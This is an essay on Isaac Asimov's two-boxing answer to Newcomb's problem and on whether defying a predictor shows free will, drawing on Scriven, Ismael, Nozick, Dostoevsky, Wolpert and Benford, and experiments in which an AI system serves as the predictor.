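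Ronald Bakst, who spends his time designing mathematical games, earns Multivac's trust by testifying against a man who attacked one of its outlets. His friends think he is a traitor. He then gives Multivac a problem about combinations of genes that is large enough to distract it, and pulls apart a joint at the one point where a break will bring down the whole network. In the final scene, which Creative Computing included in a 1976 anthology, he tells the others, "I have given us our freedom." None of them answers, and the story ends with Bakst asking uncertainly, "Isn't that what you want?"

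No published source appears to link Asimov's story about Bakst and Multivac to his letter on Newcomb's problem, though the two have similarities. In both, Asimov treats comfort or money as what people get in return for slavery. His first title for the story was "Mathematical Games", which was also the name of Gardner's column. Bakst also succeeds with a trick that some of the magazine's readers had hoped to play on the Predictor, by seeming obedient until the last moment and then changing sides. But the title has a simpler explanation, since mathematical games are Bakst's occupation and he treats Multivac's network as one of them. Asimov's introduction presents the story as being about "man versus machine" and doesn't mention predictors.

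Unlike Asimov's two-boxer, Bakst also gives up the comfort and safety of five million people without asking them, and their silence suggests that they may not have wanted him to. Asimov expressed no such doubts in the letter.

The story may not reflect what Asimov believed. He warned the interviewers in 1976 that authors don't always accept the points their stories make. After years of writing stories in which robots were safe, he wrote one in which they were dangerous, because he had thought of a dramatic plot. When readers sent him indignant letters, he answered that he wasn't going to allow his "own beliefs to get in the way".

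## What does defying a predictor show about freedom?

Bakst could defeat Multivac because it had not predicted that he would try. Asimov gave up that advantage when he wrote to a magazine that he would take both boxes "without hesitation". A Predictor who had read his letter could forecast his choice without a brain scanner, and would leave the second box empty. So Asimov's defiance is at least as predictable as a one-boxer's obedience, and announcing it made it even easier to predict.

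Asimov expected God to foresee his choice and called the choice a vote. He was not trying to surprise God, so this objection is not a serious one. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, mentions votes that people cast only to show support. Such a voter loses nothing if pollsters know in advance how he will vote. A party's most loyal supporters are the easiest to predict, and their votes still express loyalty.

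The reply limits what Asimov's vote can show, though. If a foreseen vote is as good as an unforeseen one, casting it is evidence only that the voter would like to have free will, not that he has it.

It may also seem odd for a determinist to cast such a vote, since he thinks earlier events settled how he would vote. Nozick discussed a similar puzzle about belief in his commentary for Gardner's column. C. S. Lewis had argued that no determinist can rationally believe in determinism, because if it is true, something caused that belief too, perhaps chemical events in the brain that have nothing to do with reasons. Nozick answered that the causes might work through reasons, so that only good arguments convince the person. For example, you know a magazine is in front of you only if its presence helps explain your belief. He suggested that if we don't mind facts causing our beliefs, we may also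 mind less if the fact that one action is better than another causes us to choose it.

If Asimov takes both boxes because he wishes he had free will, his choice expresses that wish, whatever caused it. If a psychologist had wired his arm to grab both boxes, taking them would express nothing. So a determinist can coherently take both boxes as a vote for free will, as long as he doesn't expect the vote to make determinism false.

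Asimov's argument is weaker when he blames the one-boxer. Nozick admitted that his own approach works comfortably for right acts but is hard to extend to wrong ones, where questions of responsibility are most pressing. If earlier events gave the one-boxer his love of money, a determinist still has to explain why the one-boxer deserves contempt for it.

### Would a wrong forecast prove free will?

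Some of the magazine's readers thought the problem contradicted itself. They argued that if the Predictor can foresee decisions almost perfectly, then the player has no free will and makes no real choice. Nozick found this hard to accept, because the Predictor seems to be foreseeing the player's choices. He also pointed out that predictability, determinism and freedom are much more loosely connected than these readers assumed.

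A decision can be predictable without having a cause. If causes can work backward in time, an uncaused decision might cause an earlier prediction. Alternatively, the Predictor might look ahead in a "block universe", where the future exists just as the past does. Determinism also does not guarantee predictability, even in principle, because the laws of nature might fix every event and yet be impossible to apply by any step-by-step calculation.

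Lacking a cause doesn't make an act free, either. If your hand shot out and took both boxes for no reason, nobody would hold you responsible. A free act must meet some further condition, and Nozick complained that nobody had satisfactorily said what it was. He added that this condition, if found, might be enough by itself, even for acts that have causes.

Catching God in a mistake, as Asimov hoped to do, would not have settled whether Asimov had free will. A choice that God failed to foresee might have been a random event in Asimov's brain, and one that God foresaw might still have had no cause.

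The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* suggests that determinism frightens people because we dislike the thought that we are marionettes, controlled by physical necessity that reaches back into the distant past, whether or not any demon or God can predict what we will do. If that is right, God is an odd target for Asimov's protest, because a God who merely foresees a choice doesn't cause it, and, as Craig argued, a foreseen act can still be free.

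### What if the Predictor announced its forecast?

People usually defy a prediction by hearing it and doing the opposite. The player in Newcomb's problem cannot set out to do this, because nobody tells him the prediction. Asimov takes both boxes, which is what he guesses God expects him to do.

Taking both boxes would defy God's prediction only if God had told Asimov that he would take just one. If God had told him that he would take both, Asimov could prove God wrong only by taking the second box alone.

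The philosopher Scriven argued that some people can escape even a secret forecast. He called a person "contrapredictive" if proving the predictor wrong matters more to him than any difference between his options. Suppose such a person knows everything the predictor knows about him and has time to work out what follows from it. If this information correctly implied that he would turn left, he could work that out and would turn right. The information must therefore imply either a false forecast or none.

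Critics might say that this assumes free will from the start, since someone who knew everything about a person might name an act that the person could not avoid. Scriven proposed an experiment in reply. A predictor announces a guess about whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, and Scriven turns the other way. There is one chance in two that an omniscient predictor would have said the opposite. After ten rounds, the chance that an omniscient predictor would have said the opposite every time is 1 in 1,024. Scriven concluded that he had "free will" in this limited sense, though he called the feat "fairly trivial".

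*Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, by Lewis and Richardson (1966), points out a gap in Scriven's argument about secret forecasts. The predictor has to calculate what the other person will do, including that person's calculations, and the other person has to duplicate the predictor's. How much work each must do depends on how much the other does, so it may be impossible for both to finish. If only the predictor finishes, the forecast succeeds, and if he doesn't finish, he can only guess. For any predictor there may be someone who can defy it, but it doesn't follow that any one person can defy every predictor.

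In Newcomb's problem the player is even worse off, because the closed second box keeps him from knowing what the Predictor knows. Scriven thought that God could foresee the acts of contrary people only by keeping his knowledge from them, as the box does, or by taking away their capacity to be contrary. Scriven excluded supernatural foresight from his argument, so it doesn't apply to a God who simply sees the future.

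In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) focuses on announced forecasts, so neither side has to finish calculating first. She imagines a box with a red light and a green light. When told which color it will flash, it flashes the other. Anyone could build such a box, and it could be entirely deterministic. Yet no predictor that has to tell the box its forecast can be right.

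Ismael gives two reasons why this is compatible with determinism, which seems to imply that someone who knew enough about the past could predict anything. First, only the *total* state of the world fixes what happens next, and a predictor inside the world can never know that it has the total. However many past events it has listed, one more object somewhere could change the result. In relativity, some influences on a future event have not yet had time to reach the predictor, a point close to George Fredericks's complaint to the magazine about light signals. Second, an announced forecast becomes one of the causes of the event it is about. The predictor would have to take its own announcement into account, and whatever it then announced would be wrong. Someone who heard the announcement and kept quiet could easily predict what the box would do.

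Determinism doesn't imply that anyone could truthfully tell you what you are about to do. But successful defiance doesn't prove that you have the kind of free will that determinism rules out, because a box with two lights can also falsify a prediction. Ismael is cautious about free will, but she thinks the ability to falsify any forecast we hear has a good claim to be "the sense in which we are free". If she is right, Asimov already had one kind of freedom, though Newcomb's rules gave him no chance to use it.

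The narrator of Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* (1864), a bitter former civil servant, supposes that science will one day find the laws of human behaviour and list everyone's future acts in a table, like logarithms. He argues that people would rebel, because they want independent choice more than their own advantage, and would do harmful and stupid things to prove that they are not piano keys. If the table could predict even that, he says, they would go mad on purpose.

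The narrator refuses to be a piano key much as Asimov refuses to be a slave, and both men would rather suffer a loss than give in. But the narrator also wants to escape the table, and he fails if it lists his defiance. A scientist who could calculate all the other chaos could presumably calculate his madness too. If everyone could read the table, he wouldn't need to go mad, because he could look up his next act and do something else. He would be in the position of Newcomb's player only if the table were secret. Foreseen defiance isn't a problem for Asimov, because his vote doesn't depend on escaping the forecast.

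### Which game did Asimov think he was playing?

Wolpert and Benford argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are answering different questions. They call the one-boxer Fearful and the two-boxer Realist, and describe each by what the player and the Predictor are free to set:

| | The player sets | The Predictor sets |
|---|---|---|
| Fearful's game | How likely he is to make each choice | How likely each forecast is, *given* the choice |
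| Realist's game | How likely he is to make each choice, *whatever* the forecast | How likely each forecast is |

These correspond to two ways of writing the probability of a choice and a forecast together:

- Fearful: *P*(choice) × *P*(forecast given choice)
- Realist: *P*(forecast) × *P*(choice given forecast)

Either formula is correct for any pair of events. The paradox comes from assuming that the player and the Predictor can both set their parts freely. If the player takes both boxes with a probability of three quarters, whatever the forecast, the Predictor cannot be right 99 per cent of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers. If it always forecasts two-boxing, for example, it is right about every two-boxer and wrong about every one-boxer. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the player should take one box in Fearful's game and both in Realist's, so Newcomb's problem has a clear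 answer once we say which game it is.

The clash disappears if the player is certain to make one particular choice, as Asimov was. His behaviour fits both games, which differ only in what he could have expected from taking one box. Asimov says he would be giving up a million dollars, so he thinks he is in Fearful's game. But he makes Realist's choice and wishes he had Realist's freedom to choose independently of any forecast, so his vote for free will is in effect a vote to be playing Realist's game.

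Wolpert and Benford say that their solution doesn't need the concept of free will, although they describe each game as a different interpretation of it. Many two-boxers would reject their description of Realist, because two-boxers don't have to believe that the choice and the forecast are statistically independent. They can admit that the choice is good evidence about the forecast and still deny that it affects the forecast.

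### Do people defy predictors in experiments?

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested a small version of Newcomb's problem with an AI system as the Predictor. Their four online studies had 1,305 participants. In the main task, the first box held $1 and the second held $3 or nothing. They told participants that the AI had already predicted their choice and that nothing could change the contents, but didn't say how accurate the AI was. In the control groups, a random device determined the contents of the second box.

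In the first study, 41 per cent of participants took only the second box when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 per cent with a random wheel. In the second, 45 per cent did so with the AI and 15.3 per cent with a random generator. Chatting with the AI beforehand made no significant difference. Across both studies, the odds of giving up the guaranteed dollar were 3.39 times as high with the AI.

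Naito and Shirado say that over 40 per cent of participants treated the AI as a predictive authority. This figure, inferred from participants' choices, probably overstates the AI's influence, because some people took one box even when the contents were random. One-boxing was between 15 and 30 percentage points more common than in the controls. Participants in the second study expected the AI to be right about 62 per cent of the time, whichever choice they had made. With these prizes, the evidential calculation favours one-boxing only if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time, so many of the one-boxers may not have followed that calculation.

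The AI's forecasts didn't depend on what people chose. In the first study it always "predicted" one-boxing, so everyone who took both boxes got $4. The participants were therefore in Realist's game, though many of the one-boxers reasoned as if they were in Fearful's. Because they were in Realist's game, one-boxing lowered the group's earnings, by between 10.7 and 42.9 per cent depending on what the AI forecast.

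A few participants described defying the AI, but they did so by taking *one* box. One expected the AI to predict a careful choice and "did the opposite". Another, who had chatted with it, thought it would see them as risk-averse and also tried to do the opposite. If they were right about its prediction, the second box was empty and they gave up a dollar to prove the AI wrong. Two-boxers more often said that they had ignored the prediction or made their own decision. Naito and Shirado present these answers as representative examples, without counts, so they don't show how common defiance was.

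Belief in free will or determinism was not associated with what people chose. This doesn't count for or against Asimov's motive, because he wanted free will but didn't believe in it, and the survey didn't ask whether participants wanted it. In another of the studies, which used imaginary situations, one participant came closer to his attitude, preferring to miss a job interview through "my own decision" rather than an AI's. The experiment shows that people can take a forecast seriously and still choose both boxes, as Asimov did, but it cannot show how many would give up money to make that gesture.

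In *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) tested whether seeing a forecast of their own choice changes what people choose. They had 754 people decide how much of a sum of money to give to a stranger. An AI trained on about 15,700 earlier decisions forecast a range for each person, and some people saw the forecast before deciding. Overall, seeing it didn't make people significantly more likely to give an amount outside the range. But among people who scored high on a test of reactance, the tendency to resist threats to one's freedom, those who saw the forecast fell about 3.8 percentage points further below the range than those who didn't.

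Gorny and colleagues explain such behaviour with a model in which people enjoy believing that they are free, and defy forecasts to strengthen that belief. Asimov's motive is different, since he expected to remain a determinist after choosing. The reactant participants kept more money by giving less than the AI had forecast, so it is hard to separate their defiance from self-interest. Gorny and colleagues also describe a 1975 experiment in which people chose between card designs after hearing that a personality test had predicted their choices. They went against the predictions more often when the experimenters had described the test as fairly or highly accurate. Those participants received a flat payment, so defying the test did not reduce their pay.
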